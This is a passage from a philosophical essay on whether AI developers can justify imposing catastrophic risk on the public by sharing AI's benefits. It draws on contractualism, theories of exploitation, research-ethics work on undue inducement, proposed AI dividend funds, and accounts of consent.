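The lottery gives each person an expected 158 years and equal shares give each person 54, compared with 40 without AI. The ex ante Pareto principle therefore requires the lottery. But nine in ten people miss out under the lottery even if the launch succeeds. With full information, they would refuse a launch that was going to fail and would have no reason to want one that was going to succeed. Under equal shares, they would want any launch that was going to succeed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's reasoning therefore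 supports equal shares here, even though the average is far lower.

Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. "The girl in Azerbaijan" may have a one in ten chance of winning a lottery, while "the person who draws the last losing ticket" has none, even if they are the same person. So "everyone gains in expectation" is ambiguous until we say which descriptions count. With a purely shared risk, everyone has the same chance of dying under any description, but their chances of benefiting can still differ.

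If everyone were certain to gain from a successful launch but some gained much more than others, the objection would be even weaker. A girl who knew the launch would succeed might reasonably want a larger share, but she would still want it to go ahead, even if she got only a few extra years and a shareholder got centuries.

### How much sharing each view requires

On the ex ante view, a developer might not need to make the girl better off. A 1% chance of losing 40 years shortens her expected life by about five months. A patient who would lose ten years without an AI-designed cure has a stronger complaint against stopping AI than the girl has against continuing it, so contractualists might allow the risk even if she got nothing. But Endörfer points out that people at risk can reject a principle that offers no compensation if another would compensate them without burdening others much more.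 So on this view the developer must share the benefits mainly because sharing is feasible. It can compensate her in advance or only if things go well, as long as her prospects improve enough.

Ex post contractualists also require that anyone whom AI injures receive enough to repair the harm, which an equal dividend won't do. Money can't repair a death, but saving other lives might justify it. Endörfer thinks that if speeding ambulances kill one person and save two, the extra life saved can decide in favour of letting them speed, because the losses on both sides are of the same kind. By this reasoning, a developer who expected AI to kill people could appeal to the deaths it would prevent, but not to the income it would provide. By Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument, people also shouldn't have to risk their lives for a success that gives them nothing.

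On both views, even a generous share of the benefits can fail to justify the risk. Endörfer imagines someone who aims a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger, and fully compensates the stranger for any injury. Contractualists of both kinds can condemn this however large the compensation, because people have reason to object to being treated that way. Whether imposing AI risk without consent is similarly objectionable depends on how much consent matters.

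Yunmeng Cai, an ex ante contractualist whom Endörfer quotes, sets the most demanding condition for an AI developer. She argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if "a similar benefit could be achieved with a lower level of risk". Vaccine 2 is justifiable partly because the only safer option would paralyse a million children. If a laboratory could make an equally good vaccine with a tenth of the risk in another month, and the children could safely wait, no parent would have to accept Vaccine 2, no matter how much better it was than no vaccine. So a developer who shows that everyone gains from AI in expectation still has to show that they wouldn't gain more if it were built more carefully.

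## Can people who receive a fair share still be exploited?

Even if everyone can expect to gain from AI, its developer could still be exploiting them. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, and the philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that people can do this through deals that leave both sides better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both the hiker and the seller gain, but the seller still seems to have wronged the hiker.

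It is hard to say how. He hasn't harmed her in the usual sense, because she is better off than if they had never met. But she is worse off than she would have been after a fair deal. If a fair price was $5, she paid $995 too much.

### The non-worseness claim

Someone who profits from a lopsided deal can defend it by pointing out that he could have done nothing. Suppose a man drives a van full of generators to a town that has lost power in a hurricane and sells them for three times the normal price. Few people would have blamed him for staying at home, but his customers would still be without power. It seems odd to say that helping them on harsh terms was worse than not helping them at all.

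Philosophers call this idea the *non-worseness claim*. It holds that dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than leaving them alone, provided that:

1. you have a right not to deal with them;
2. the deal benefits both of you;
3. you both consent; and
4. the deal harms nobody else.

Guzmán and Munger (2019) explain the reasoning in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*: if neither side is obliged to benefit the other, it can't be immoral for them to benefit each other by trading. In *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, Barnes describes how people use the claim to defend sweatshops, which pay badly but may offer the best jobs available.

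Most philosophers who study exploitation doubt the claim. *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (Vrousalis 2013) retells the fable of the ant and the grasshopper with numbers. Ant worked all summer and has shelter to spare, while Grasshopper sang and has none.

| Ant's choice | Ant gets | Grasshopper gets |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Offer shelter in return for sweatshop labour | 12 | 2 |
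| Offer free shelter | 10 | 3 |

Perhaps Ant may do nothing. But Vrousalis argues that if Ant decides to help, he must not choose the sweatshop, because he could give Grasshopper free shelter without being any worse off. Charity seems to work the same way. You may be free to keep your money, but if you give it away, it seems wrong to pick a wasteful charity over an effective one. Muñoz's *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* proposes a single solution to both puzzles, which the philosopher Joe Horton had thought impossible.

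Awkwardly, this reply seems to imply that if Ant refuses to give anything away, he should do nothing, which would leave Grasshopper with 1 instead of 2. Someone could avoid this by keeping the non-worseness claim and concluding that doing nothing is worse than we thought, so that people who stay home after a hurricane also deserve blame. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* instead separates what an employer owes a worker from what everyone else should do. The employer can wrong the worker by paying too little, even if outsiders shouldn't ban the arrangement, since a ban would leave the worker without the job.

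According to the non-worseness claim, if someone has a right not to make a deal, making it can't be morally worse than not making it, as long as both sides benefit and consent. Even if this is true, AI developers can't rely on it. They have a right not to build AI, and perhaps everyone would gain in expectation if they did build it. But the people exposed to the risks have not consented, and the claim does not cover deals that endanger outsiders.

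### A payment of 12 and a payment of 50

Suppose a project is worth 100 to a developer before it pays anyone, and the project's risk has an expected cost of 10 to the people exposed to it. The total gain is 90. If the developer pays them 12, they gain 2 and the developer gains 88. If it pays them 50, they gain 40 and the developer gains 50. Splitting the gain equally would require a payment of 55.

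Whether the developer exploits the exposed depends on what we think is wrong with exploitation:

| What is wrong | Payment of 12 | Payment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| An unfair price | Exploitation, if a fair price is higher | Probably no exploitation |
| Disrespect for people's needs | Exploitation of people whose basic needs remain unmet | The same, but probably of fewer people |
| Profiting from an earlier injustice | Exploitation, if the injustice lowered the payment | Probably no exploitation |
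| Domination | Exploitation | Exploitation |

#### An unfair price

Wertheimer thinks a fair price is what people would pay in a competitive market where neither side takes advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke similarly thought that if anchors usually sell for £100, a merchant must not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000.

There is no established market price for permission to endanger humanity. If many populations could bear the risk and competed for the money, the payment would fall to just over 10, as London and Zollman feared would happen in drug trials, and 12 would be fair. But there is only one humanity, and several developers want its permission. If it would let only one of them go ahead, they might bid the payment up towards 100. So 12 looks too low, and 50 might be too low as well.

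A developer can still answer this objection by paying the fair price, whatever it is. If that price is above 100, the project isn't worth doing on fair terms.

People exposed to AI's risks can gain a lot from it on unfair terms. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the total gain from buying the water, and the seller still exploits her. Similarly, a developer might cure the girl in Azerbaijan of a fatal disease and still treat her unfairly, because the terms include the risk she bears. If the developer could have produced the same cure with a tenth of the risk, it exposed her to too much, however much she values the cure.

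#### Disrespect for need

Ruth Sample argues that exploitation is a failure of respect. In her view, we should help people whose basic needs are unmet, but an exploiter treats those needs as a chance to profit.

In her view, the total payment matters less than who receives it. If each unit in the example is $10 billion, a payment of 50 units is $500 billion. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that is $62.50 each, which would leave most poor people about as poor as before. If the developer instead gave all of it to the poorest tenth of humanity, each of them would get $625.

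A well-off Norwegian would have no complaint based on need even if the developer paid her nothing. This seems to be a gap in the account, since people can also treat the rich unfairly, for example by paying them far too little for a yacht.

#### An earlier injustice

Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation depends on an earlier injustice. One person exploits another if, because of that injustice, the exploiter gains more and the other person gains less than they otherwise would have. Suppose corrupt governments have left people exposed to AI's risks so poor that they would settle for 12, when they would otherwise have held out for 30. A developer that pays them 12 gains 18 from their mistreatment, even if it had nothing to do with those governments. Steiner (2017) argues in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice* that exploitation can be unintentional, so the developer need not mean to profit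 from the injustice. A payment of 50 would more than cover the shortfall.

If only bad luck had put the exposed people in a weak position, Steiner would find no exploitation even at 12. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects that if a hiker got lost through her own poor planning, someone could still exploit her by demanding everything she owned in return for a rescue. He seems right about the hiker, so Steiner's account probably misses some cases.

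#### Domination

Vrousalis defines exploitation as a form of domination in which you enrich yourself by using your power over someone who is vulnerable. He imagines people stuck in a deep pit with occasional mudslides. One of them is near the top and has a rope. The mudslides would be dangerous even if he weren't there, but the rope gives him power over the people below, and he exploits them if he makes them sign sweatshop contracts before he throws it to them. An AI developer has similar power over the people exposed to the risks of its systems, because their safety depends on how carefully it tests those systems and whether it releases them.

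A larger payment doesn't remove that power. In another of Vrousalis's examples, identical twins agree to toss a coin and make the loser the winner's slave for life. They started as equals and both agreed freely, but the winner now dominates the loser. Vrousalis concludes that "there can be fair exploitings". He also argues that a basic income wouldn't end exploitation, because people with more wealth could still use their power over people with less.

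Suppose the developer pays people 50 this year for bearing a risk whose expected harm is valued at 10. Next year it builds a more dangerous system, which raises the expected harm to 60, and leaves the payment unchanged. These people now have a net loss of 10 a year and still can't refuse. The original payment was generous, but the developer could change the terms without asking them.

The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that using someone's vulnerability isn't wrong unless the result is also unfair. If you are hungry and I sell you a sandwich at the normal price, I profit from your hunger but do nothing wrong. Vrousalis (2016) replies that this view reduces exploitation to unfairness and misses some real cases. Arneson's objection is convincing in the sandwich case, partly because you can go to another shop. It is less convincing when a company's mistake could kill you and you can't opt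 out.

Snyder (2024) writes in *Exploitation without Fairness* that fairness accounts of exploitation have dominated applied ethics. Ferguson argues in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* that we can't sustain the common view that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair. If he is right, a developer shouldn't assume that paying a fair price answers the charge of exploitation.

### Exploitation or a taking?

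The hiker hands over her money and a sweatshop worker signs a contract, but the girl in Azerbaijan makes no deal with the developer. She would face the same risk if she sent the money back. Similarly, if the baker lit a wood-fired oven with a cracked flue and pushed €50 under each resident's door, it would be strange to accuse her of driving a hard bargain, because the residents never bargained with her.

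The economist John Roemer's definition of exploitation, which Vrousalis discusses, requires that the exploiters would be worse off if the people they exploit left with what they own. A factory owner would lose profits if the workers left. But if the girl's village moved to another planet, the developer would lose nothing and would save the village's share of the payment. If everybody left, the developer would lose the profits it makes by selling them products, but it gains nothing more by endangering them. People whose writing helped train the developer's models did give it something, so they have a better case for calling themselves exploited.

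Vrousalis's account also fits the girl's case poorly. He understands power over someone as the ability to get them to do something, and exploitation as extracting a benefit from them. The developer doesn't get her to do anything. She has a serious complaint if her life depends on what the developer does, but that doesn't mean the developer is exploiting her.

Her complaint is probably better described as an objection to having something taken from her. Suppose that tests costing 5 would remove a risk that leaves the people exposed to it worse off by 10. A developer that skips the tests saves 5 by using up other people's safety as if it were free, much as a factory saves money by dumping waste in a river. If the girl has a right not to be put in serious danger without her agreement, the developer violates that right directly, which is closer to robbery than to driving a hard bargain.

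She may not have such a right. A right against every risk would forbid driving, so any plausible right must cover only risks that are too large or lack a good enough justification. Someone who thinks AI risk is tiny could therefore deny that developers take anything from her. But that argument depends on the size of the risk and has little to do with the payment.

Unfair compensation and taking something without permission are wrongs that need different remedies. The developer can fix the first by offering more, but for the second it needs permission, or some authority to act without it. A government can demolish your house to build a road if it follows the law and pays you, but a private company that demolished it without your permission would wrong you even if it paid you twice what the house was worth.

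Whether people chose to accept a risk also affects what outsiders should do. Banning a sweatshop can leave its workers with no job, so outsiders have reason to respect their decision to work there. Stopping a project that pays 12 would similarly deprive the people exposed to its risks of the 2 they expected to gain. But they never decided to accept those risks, so stopping the project wouldn't override a decision they had made.

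### Does competition excuse developers?

Developers could reply that they have no fairer option. If one developer pays 50 and its rival pays 12, the rival has 38 more to spend on chips and researchers and may soon overtake it. The people exposed to the risk would then face the same danger and receive less.

This could excuse a low payment by a firm that can't afford more. In a very competitive market, a factory owner who doubled wages might go out of business. But a developer that keeps 88 can afford more, even if it would rather spend the money on staying ahead. And if a rule required every developer to pay 50, none would fall behind by doing so. Altman has proposed a rule of this kind, under which each leading American developer would give 5% of its stock, though only Americans would benefit. Competition would be a poor excuse for a developer that opposed such a rule.

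Competition is a weaker excuse for imposing the risk itself. Vrousalis describes three thugs, each too weak to rob a man alone. One threatens that the gang will attack the man, takes his money and runs off without sharing it. His own weakness is no defence, because he uses the gang's power to dominate the man. Similarly, each developer benefits from a situation in which the people exposed to the risk can't stop any of the developers. Vrousalis also thinks that someone can be forced to exploit another person, so a developer with no alternative could still be exploiting people. In any case, developers can choose not to build the system.

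Developers might answer that their rivals would build the AI anyway, which is their best argument. Suppose a careful developer joins the race and its safety work reduces the expected harm to everyone from 10 to 8. People exposed to the risk are better off because it joined, so joining may be justified. But a man who joins a gang to stop the others from beating their victim should still give back his share of the money. Similarly, even a developer that was right to join the race has no claim to keep more of the profits than it needs to reduce the risk. It would also have to show that it lowers the risk overall, since a new competitor could make the others hurry.

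Ignorance is not much of an excuse either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ferguson defends an account on which exploiters must believe, or be such that they ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other person. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, so the company can hardly say it had no reason to ask whether it was wronging anyone.

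### What a fair share can repair

A developer can correct an unfair price afterwards. If it paid 12 when it owed 50, it can pay the other 38 plus interest. It can also direct the money to people whose basic needs are unmet, or to people who could be paid little because they had been mistreated earlier.

Money is a much poorer remedy for taking away someone's choice. A person who would have accepted 50 if the developer had asked has lost little once they receive it. But suppose the girl's mother would have refused any sum, because she won't gamble with her daughter's life. Raising the payment from 50 to 80 wouldn't answer her objection, and she might reasonably find the higher offer insulting.

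Giving people shares in an AI developer could reduce its domination of them if the shares carried enough votes to stop a dangerous launch. Shares without votes might be worth almost as much, so the developer could pay people a fair price in stock without giving them any more power over its decisions.

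## Do generous benefits corrupt public acceptance of risk?

Votes in an AI developer would protect people only if they used those votes to stop dangerous launches. Someone who receives a large dividend from the developer loses money when it cancels a launch. She may weigh the danger properly and decide the money is worth it, or the money may distort her judgment of the danger. Research ethicists have worried about the second possibility for decades.

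### When an offer becomes undue

The 1979 *Belmont Report*, in which a national commission set out the principles behind American research rules, describes two ways to undermine someone's consent. *Coercion* is an overt threat of harm made to get someone to comply. *Undue influence* is an offer of "an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward". CIOMS's *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans* call this *undue inducement*, and apply the term to payments that override people's deeply held beliefs as well as their better judgement.

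Suppose the baker needs a resident's signature before she can light her wood-fired oven. If she threatens to block his front door until he signs, she coerces him. If she offers him €5,000 and he signs after reading the fire inspector's report, she has made him a good offer. But if he wants the money so badly that he signs without opening the report, the offer is an undue inducement. She pays €5,000 in both cases, so the amount alone can't show whether an offer is undue. Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, call undue inducement a corruption of judgement and distinguish it from coercion. This seems right, because the resident can still say no.

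An offer of money can become something like a threat once people rely on the payments. The Belmont Report classes threatening to withdraw health services that someone would otherwise be entitled to as undue influence. An AI developer that had paid the public a dividend for ten years could similarly warn voters that a new safety law would end it.

CIOMS has a stricter rule for people who give permission on someone else's behalf. The guardian of a patient with severe dementia may claim travel and other costs but may not be paid, because she would then profit from a risk to the patient. American voters deciding whether a company could launch a dangerous system would be in the guardian's position, because they would also be deciding for the girl in Azerbaijan. Any of the proposed American funds would pay these voters, which CIOMS does not allow for guardians.

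### Emanuel's argument

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks charges of undue inducement are almost always mistaken. According to Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, he and his colleagues think an offer is an undue inducement only if it is very attractive, undermines someone's judgement, and leads them to take serious risks that threaten their fundamental interests. If a laboratory offers you $10,000 to sit in a comfortable chair for an hour, you may stop thinking clearly, but the offer isn't an undue inducement because sitting there won't harm you.

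His argument in *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004) is roughly this:

1. An inducement is undue only if it leads someone to take an unreasonable risk of serious harm.
2. A trial that meets the other ethical requirements doesn't carry such a risk.
3. So no payment for joining that trial can be an undue inducement.

If an ethics committee approves a trial that is too dangerous, Emanuel blames the committee and not the payment.

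*The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) accepts most of this but rejects step 1. It argues that, even if a trial is safe, an offer can also be undue if someone who doesn't want to take part can't resist it. It suggests limiting incentives to about €100, on top of expenses and fair pay for people's time. That limit seems too strict, since most people do some work they would refuse if they didn't need the money. But the objection is stronger when someone has a moral reason to refuse, as the girl's mother would if she thought it wrong to gamble with her daughter's life.

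For AI, the main problem is step 2. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models but can't forbid companies to launch them. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from its market, but companies don't need its approval before launching one, and a withdrawal from Europe wouldn't protect anyone from a system running in California. Emanuel relies on ethics committees to limit the risks of trials, and no independent body yet does this for AI. By his reasoning, people could therefore be unduly induced to accept AI's risks.

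### What the experiments found

In 2004 the physician Scott Halpern and colleagues described hypothetical trials of blood-pressure drugs to 126 patients with high blood pressure. They varied the risk of side effects, the chance of getting a placebo, and the payment, which ranged from $100 to $2,000. Patients were more willing to join when the payment was higher or the risk was lower. If money made people overlook danger, the risk should have mattered less to them as the payment rose. The researchers found no evidence that it did.

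People may behave differently when the money is real, so Halpern, Volpp and colleagues repeated the test in two actual trials (*Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, 2021). One compared ways to help 654 smokers quit, and the other evaluated a programme to get 642 hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly assigned each person an offer.

| Trial | Joined for no payment | Joined for the middle offer | Joined for the top offer |
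|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 21.8% | 35.9% for $200 | 47.1% for $500 |
| Walking in hospital | 45.4% | 48.1% for $100 | 43.0% for $300 |

The money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial but made no clear difference in the other trial. Each person also rated the research's risk on a ten-point scale. Larger offers did not make this rating matter less to people's decisions about enrolling in either trial, and they had no significant effect on the rating or on how long people spent reading about the risks.

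This is good evidence about ordinary trials but little evidence about catastrophic risk, since nobody in the smoking trial was accepting a 1 in 100 chance of death for $500. The Hospitalist quotes Halpern as saying that the results should settle worries about "moderate incentives in low-risk trials".

Large payments may even make people more careful. In three experiments, Cryder, London and colleagues (2010, *Informative inducement*) varied the payment for taking part in potentially risky studies. People thought the better-paid studies were riskier and spent longer reading about the risks. Some of the Swiss villagers whom researchers asked about a paid nuclear waste repository may also have taken the payment as a sign of risk and been put off by it.

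Washington University in St. Louis' *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels* reports that people assume a study's payment reflects its danger, but research guidelines tell researchers to base payment on time and inconvenience. A low payment could therefore reassure people about a dangerous study. An AI dividend could mislead them in the same way, because it would depend on profits or share prices. If the most dangerous developer made no profit one year, its dividend would be zero.

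People also need time to notice the warning. Another experiment offered people nothing, £25 or £1,000 to take part in research. Those offered £1,000 looked at the risk information for about five minutes on average, while those offered nothing looked for 38 seconds. But when people had to do another mental task at the same time, the pattern reversed: those offered £1,000 looked for 49 seconds and those offered nothing looked for 133. This result needs replication, but if it holds up, it is bad news for politics, because voters nearly always think about AI policy while they are busy with something else.

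Higher payments can also bias which information people look for, as *An Offer You Can't Refuse?* (2017) finds in two experiments, one of which paid people to eat insects. This bias is consistent with rational behaviour as well as with corrupted judgement. When the payment is large, you lose more by wrongly refusing, so it makes sense to look harder for reasons to accept.

### Why a useful technology seems safer

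People also hear about benefits other than payments, such as AI curing diseases or making everyone rich, and they may react to these in the opposite way.

The *affect heuristic* is a mental shortcut in which people judge a technology by their general feeling about it. If they like it, they tend to think its benefits are high and its risks are low. In reality, dangerous technologies are often the more useful ones, partly because people don't put up with a technology that is both dangerous and useless.

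In 2000 the psychologists Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested whether information about a technology's benefits would change people's opinion of its risks, and vice versa. They gave students descriptions of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Students who read that the benefits were high, with nothing about the risks, tended to rate the risks lower. Students who read that the risks were low tended to rate the benefits higher. The effect didn't appear in every case. In a separate experiment, the link between high benefit ratings and low risk ratings was stronger when people had to answer quickly.

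This is compatible with Cryder's results. If a stranger offers you $1,000, you wonder what is wrong with the deal, but you have less reason to be suspicious when you read that a technology cures cancer, because nobody seems to be asking you for anything. If that is right, a developer might lower people's guard more by talking about cures than by paying them.

The shortcut could be especially misleading for AI, because some of its benefits and dangers come from the same abilities. A system that can design a new medicine may also be able to design a new pathogen, so news that it has improved at biology should probably make people somewhat more worried. However, the students judged familiar technologies from a few sentences, and their answers may not predict how people will feel about AI after years of argument.

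### A public with shares to protect

Even people who judge the risk accurately could vote differently if they owned part of the industry. Suppose the Sanders fund existed, each American's share were worth $20,600, and Congress were considering a safety law that would delay the most dangerous systems and reduce the fund's value by 30%. The law would cost each American about $6,200. Someone who values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000, the figure Jones uses, should still support the law if it reduces her own risk by more than about 1 in 1,600. If she instead had a share of Altman's smaller fund, worth $2,350, the threshold would be 1 in 14,000. If she had no shares and nothing else to lose from the delay, she should support the law for any reduction in her risk.

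Whether this is corruption depends partly on who bears the cost. Delay can be expensive, so a voter who loses nothing from it may be too cautious, while a shareholder has a reason to take the expense seriously. But an American shareholder would count the whole loss to her country's fund and only her own country's safety, although the law protects everyone. Divided among 8 billion people, the same loss is about $260 each. If everyone valued their safety as highly as she does, reducing each person's risk by just 1 in 38,000 would make the law worthwhile. Americans would therefore have a financial reason to vote against many laws that would be good for humanity. They would have much less reason to do so if the fund belonged to everyone alive.

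Share prices also measure profits, which can differ greatly from benefits. A law that made developers share their safety research with competitors might make AI cheaper and safer but reduce the developers' profits, so shareholders could lose money.

The government would also have a conflict of interest, because it would own part of the companies it regulates. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, warns that a fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition, and suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want it as a kind of insurance. If Emanuel is right that payments are harmless only after an independent body has limited the risk, a public stake could weaken the body they depend on.

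Tobacco offers some evidence that generous benefits can corrupt public acceptance of risk. Under a 1998 settlement, cigarette companies agreed to pay American states billions of dollars a year. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict about its "light" cigarettes, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than thirty states then asked the court to reduce the bond, although most of them had sued the industry. But many states also raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in restaurants during those years, so the payments did not win the industry their general support.

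#### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982, and they defend it fiercely. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a proposal to let the government spend some of the fund's earnings. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half because the state was short of money. In 2018, Mike Dunleavy was elected governor after promising much larger payments.

This shows that voters protect a dividend once they have it. It is much harder to tell whether they also protect the oil industry. Alaskans voted in 2014 to keep a tax cut for oil companies and in 2020 against raising the companies' taxes. But the dividend may not be the reason, because the industry spent heavily on both campaigns and oil provides many of the state's jobs and much of its budget. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the legislature tightened the state's rules on oil spills even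 though residents had been receiving dividends for seven years. But it did so only after the disaster, and an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to tighten the rules.

Alaska is also a weak test, because the fund invests its oil money in many other things, so a new limit on drilling would barely change next year's payment. Norway's fund also spreads its investments widely. According to Zuckerman, it holds well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 for each Norwegian, in thousands of companies around the world.

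A fund that held only AI stock would tie people's income much more closely to the industry. The fund could weaken that tie by gradually selling the stock and buying other investments, and OpenAI's April proposal would have included investments in the wider economy from the start. Even so, Zuckerman notes that seven large technology companies with major investments in AI make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. It is now difficult to own a broad share of the American stock market without also investing in AI.

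### What 69% of Americans supported

In July 2026 the polling firm Verasight reported that 69% of the 1,690 American adults it surveyed would support forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). With that many respondents, random sampling error is only about two percentage points. The question's wording, which Stanciuc mentions among the reasons for caution, probably matters more. People might have answered differently if they had first heard about property rights or the effect on investment.

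Even if 69% is exactly right, it measures opinion about who should own the companies. Suppose a pollster asked the residents above the bakery whether the baker should give them half her profits. Most would probably say yes, including those who want her to remove the oven. Likewise, someone can think that nobody should build superintelligence and that the public should own half of any company that tries. Sanders himself wants both public ownership and a permanent ban.

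The survey also came when many people were worried about work. Stanciuc notes that technology companies accounted for nearly a third of American layoffs in the first half of 2026 while spending more on AI. A worker who expects AI to take her job has good reason to want a share of the profits, whatever she thinks about extinction.

In another poll, conducted by Gallup in 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The poll came before the recent proposals for a public stake, so it can't show whether owning shares would change people's minds.

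A randomised survey could test this. Pollsters could ask half the respondents whether they would support a law delaying more powerful AI. They could ask the other half the same question after telling them that they would each receive $2,000 a year from an AI fund, and that the law would cut this to $1,400. Both groups would also estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If the second group opposed the law more often but gave the same estimates, they would probably be knowingly trading safety for money. If their estimates were also lower, the money might have distorted their view of the danger.

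### The case for letting the money count

Miners and deep-sea divers accept danger for higher pay, and we don't usually say that the money has corrupted them. Jones's models also make the risk people should accept depend on how much they stand to gain. If a larger share of AI's profits makes someone more willing to accept its risks, they may be responding correctly to the larger benefit.

Withholding the benefits so that they don't sway people's judgement would also be perverse. The girl in Azerbaijan would be poorer and in just as much danger. Developers' current shareholders, who have the most influence, would keep their profits and their financial reasons to oppose safety laws. In medical research, some ethicists quoted by Al and colleagues think review boards should worry less about whether payments are too high and more about whether they are high enough. *An Offer You Can't Refuse?*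 looks for a way of weighing benefits and harms that would justify allowing a risky transaction but capping the payment, and finds none that fits its experimental data.

These are good reasons to pay people, but they don't show that people's acceptance is reliable evidence that the risk is reasonable. A diver can check her own air supply, but few voters can inspect an AI system or check a developer's safety claims. Trump may be right that giving Americans a share of the profits would make them like AI more, but it would not make AI safer.

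A developer could reduce the problem by paying people the same amount whatever they decided. If the baker gave every resident €5,000 before the vote, and let them keep it even if they voted no, the money would give nobody a reason to ignore the fire inspector's report. But she can do this only with money she already has, because the new oven won't make any profits to share if the residents vote against using it.

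## Can sharing the benefits replace consent or a democratic decision?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift. You are in the back with your two closest relatives. Jumping the gap would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The driver asks whether he should try it, and you say no. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström wrote in August 2025. Unlike the driver, Altman has asked hardly any of the people he might be endangering.

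Now suppose the driver jumps the gap without asking, lands safely and hands each of you €1,000. You would probably still be furious, even if you kept the money. Anyone who thinks that shared benefits can replace consent has to explain why a developer may put 8 billion people at risk without their consent if the driver may not do that to three. The best explanation is that the driver could easily have asked, while no developer could get everyone's agreement.

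### Everyone's veto

A rule requiring everyone's consent would let one person stop AI, and about 8,000 people would refuse even if only one in a million objected. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that the same rule would block everyday activities. You could forbid strangers to drive in your town, and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal, which would create a "society of stalemates".

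Häggström cites Hansson's objection that letting a majority consent for everybody isn't informed consent, because individuals can no longer opt out. Häggström accepts that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit large engineering projects, but he still thinks AI companies need the collective, democratic consent of the population.

Hansson takes a different route. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people and asks what can override it. He considers several rules, including these:

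1. *The total benefits outweigh the risk.* This would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the sake of customers elsewhere.
2. *The benefits to the person at risk outweigh the risk to her.* This would forbid strangers to drive near you, because their trips do nothing for you.
3. *The risk is part of a social system that works to her advantage.* This allows traffic, since you may drive too. But it also allows a society where a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.
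4. *The system is also equitable*, so she gets a fair share of its advantages.

Hansson proposes the last rule, which replaces individual consent with something close to benefit-sharing. Developers could claim to satisfy it if the girl in Azerbaijan could expect to gain from AI overall and her share were fair.

However, Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it leaves open who decides whether the system is fair and benefits the person exposed to the risk. Governments set the rules for traffic, and voters can replace a government that sets them badly. If AI developers make this judgement themselves, they are like a taxi driver who decides for his passengers that the jump is worth it.

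### They would have agreed

A developer might argue that people would accept the risk if they understood how much they stood to gain. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*. Doctors rely on something similar when they operate on an unconscious patient who would probably want the operation.

The standard objection is that hypothetical consent isn't consent. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. The fact that I would have agreed on Monday may show that the offer was reasonable, but it doesn't entitle you to buy the painting for $100 on Wednesday.

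The doctor's case is different because the patient can't answer and waiting would harm her. The taxi passengers are awake and can answer. Most adults could also answer a question about AI, even if nobody could follow all their answers. If the girl's mother says no, a developer can't override her refusal by claiming that she would have said yes if she were better informed.

Hansson adds that people don't all use the same rule for deciding about risk. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing the basic principles of their society, without knowing their own place in it, would try to make the worst outcome as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average prospects. Suppose people have 40 years left, and AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of letting everyone live another 100 years. Under Harsanyi's rule they would accept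 the gamble, because they could expect 90 years instead of 40. Under Rawls's rule they would refuse it, even if the risk were one in a million, although he never meant the rule for everyday risks. A developer can get either answer by choosing the rule, so the answer isn't evidence of what everyone would agree to.

### Benefits that nobody asked for

John Locke argued that people tacitly agree to obey a country's laws by enjoying its benefits, even if they only travel on its roads. A developer could similarly argue that people agree to AI's risks when they use a chatbot or accept a dividend. David Hume replied to Locke in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. The girl has even less choice, because there is nowhere she could go to escape a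 global catastrophe.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the *principle of fair play* in 1955. Under this principle, if other people follow the rules of a joint project and you benefit from their effort, you owe them a similar effort in return, even if you never consented to the arrangement. A developer might use it to argue that people who benefit from AI should also bear some of its risk.

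Robert Nozick replies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can't put you in their debt by giving you things you never requested. Suppose your neighbours find a public address system and assign each adult a day to play records, read the news and tell stories. You sometimes open your window and listen. After 138 days it is your turn. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day, even if you have enjoyed the broadcasts a good deal.

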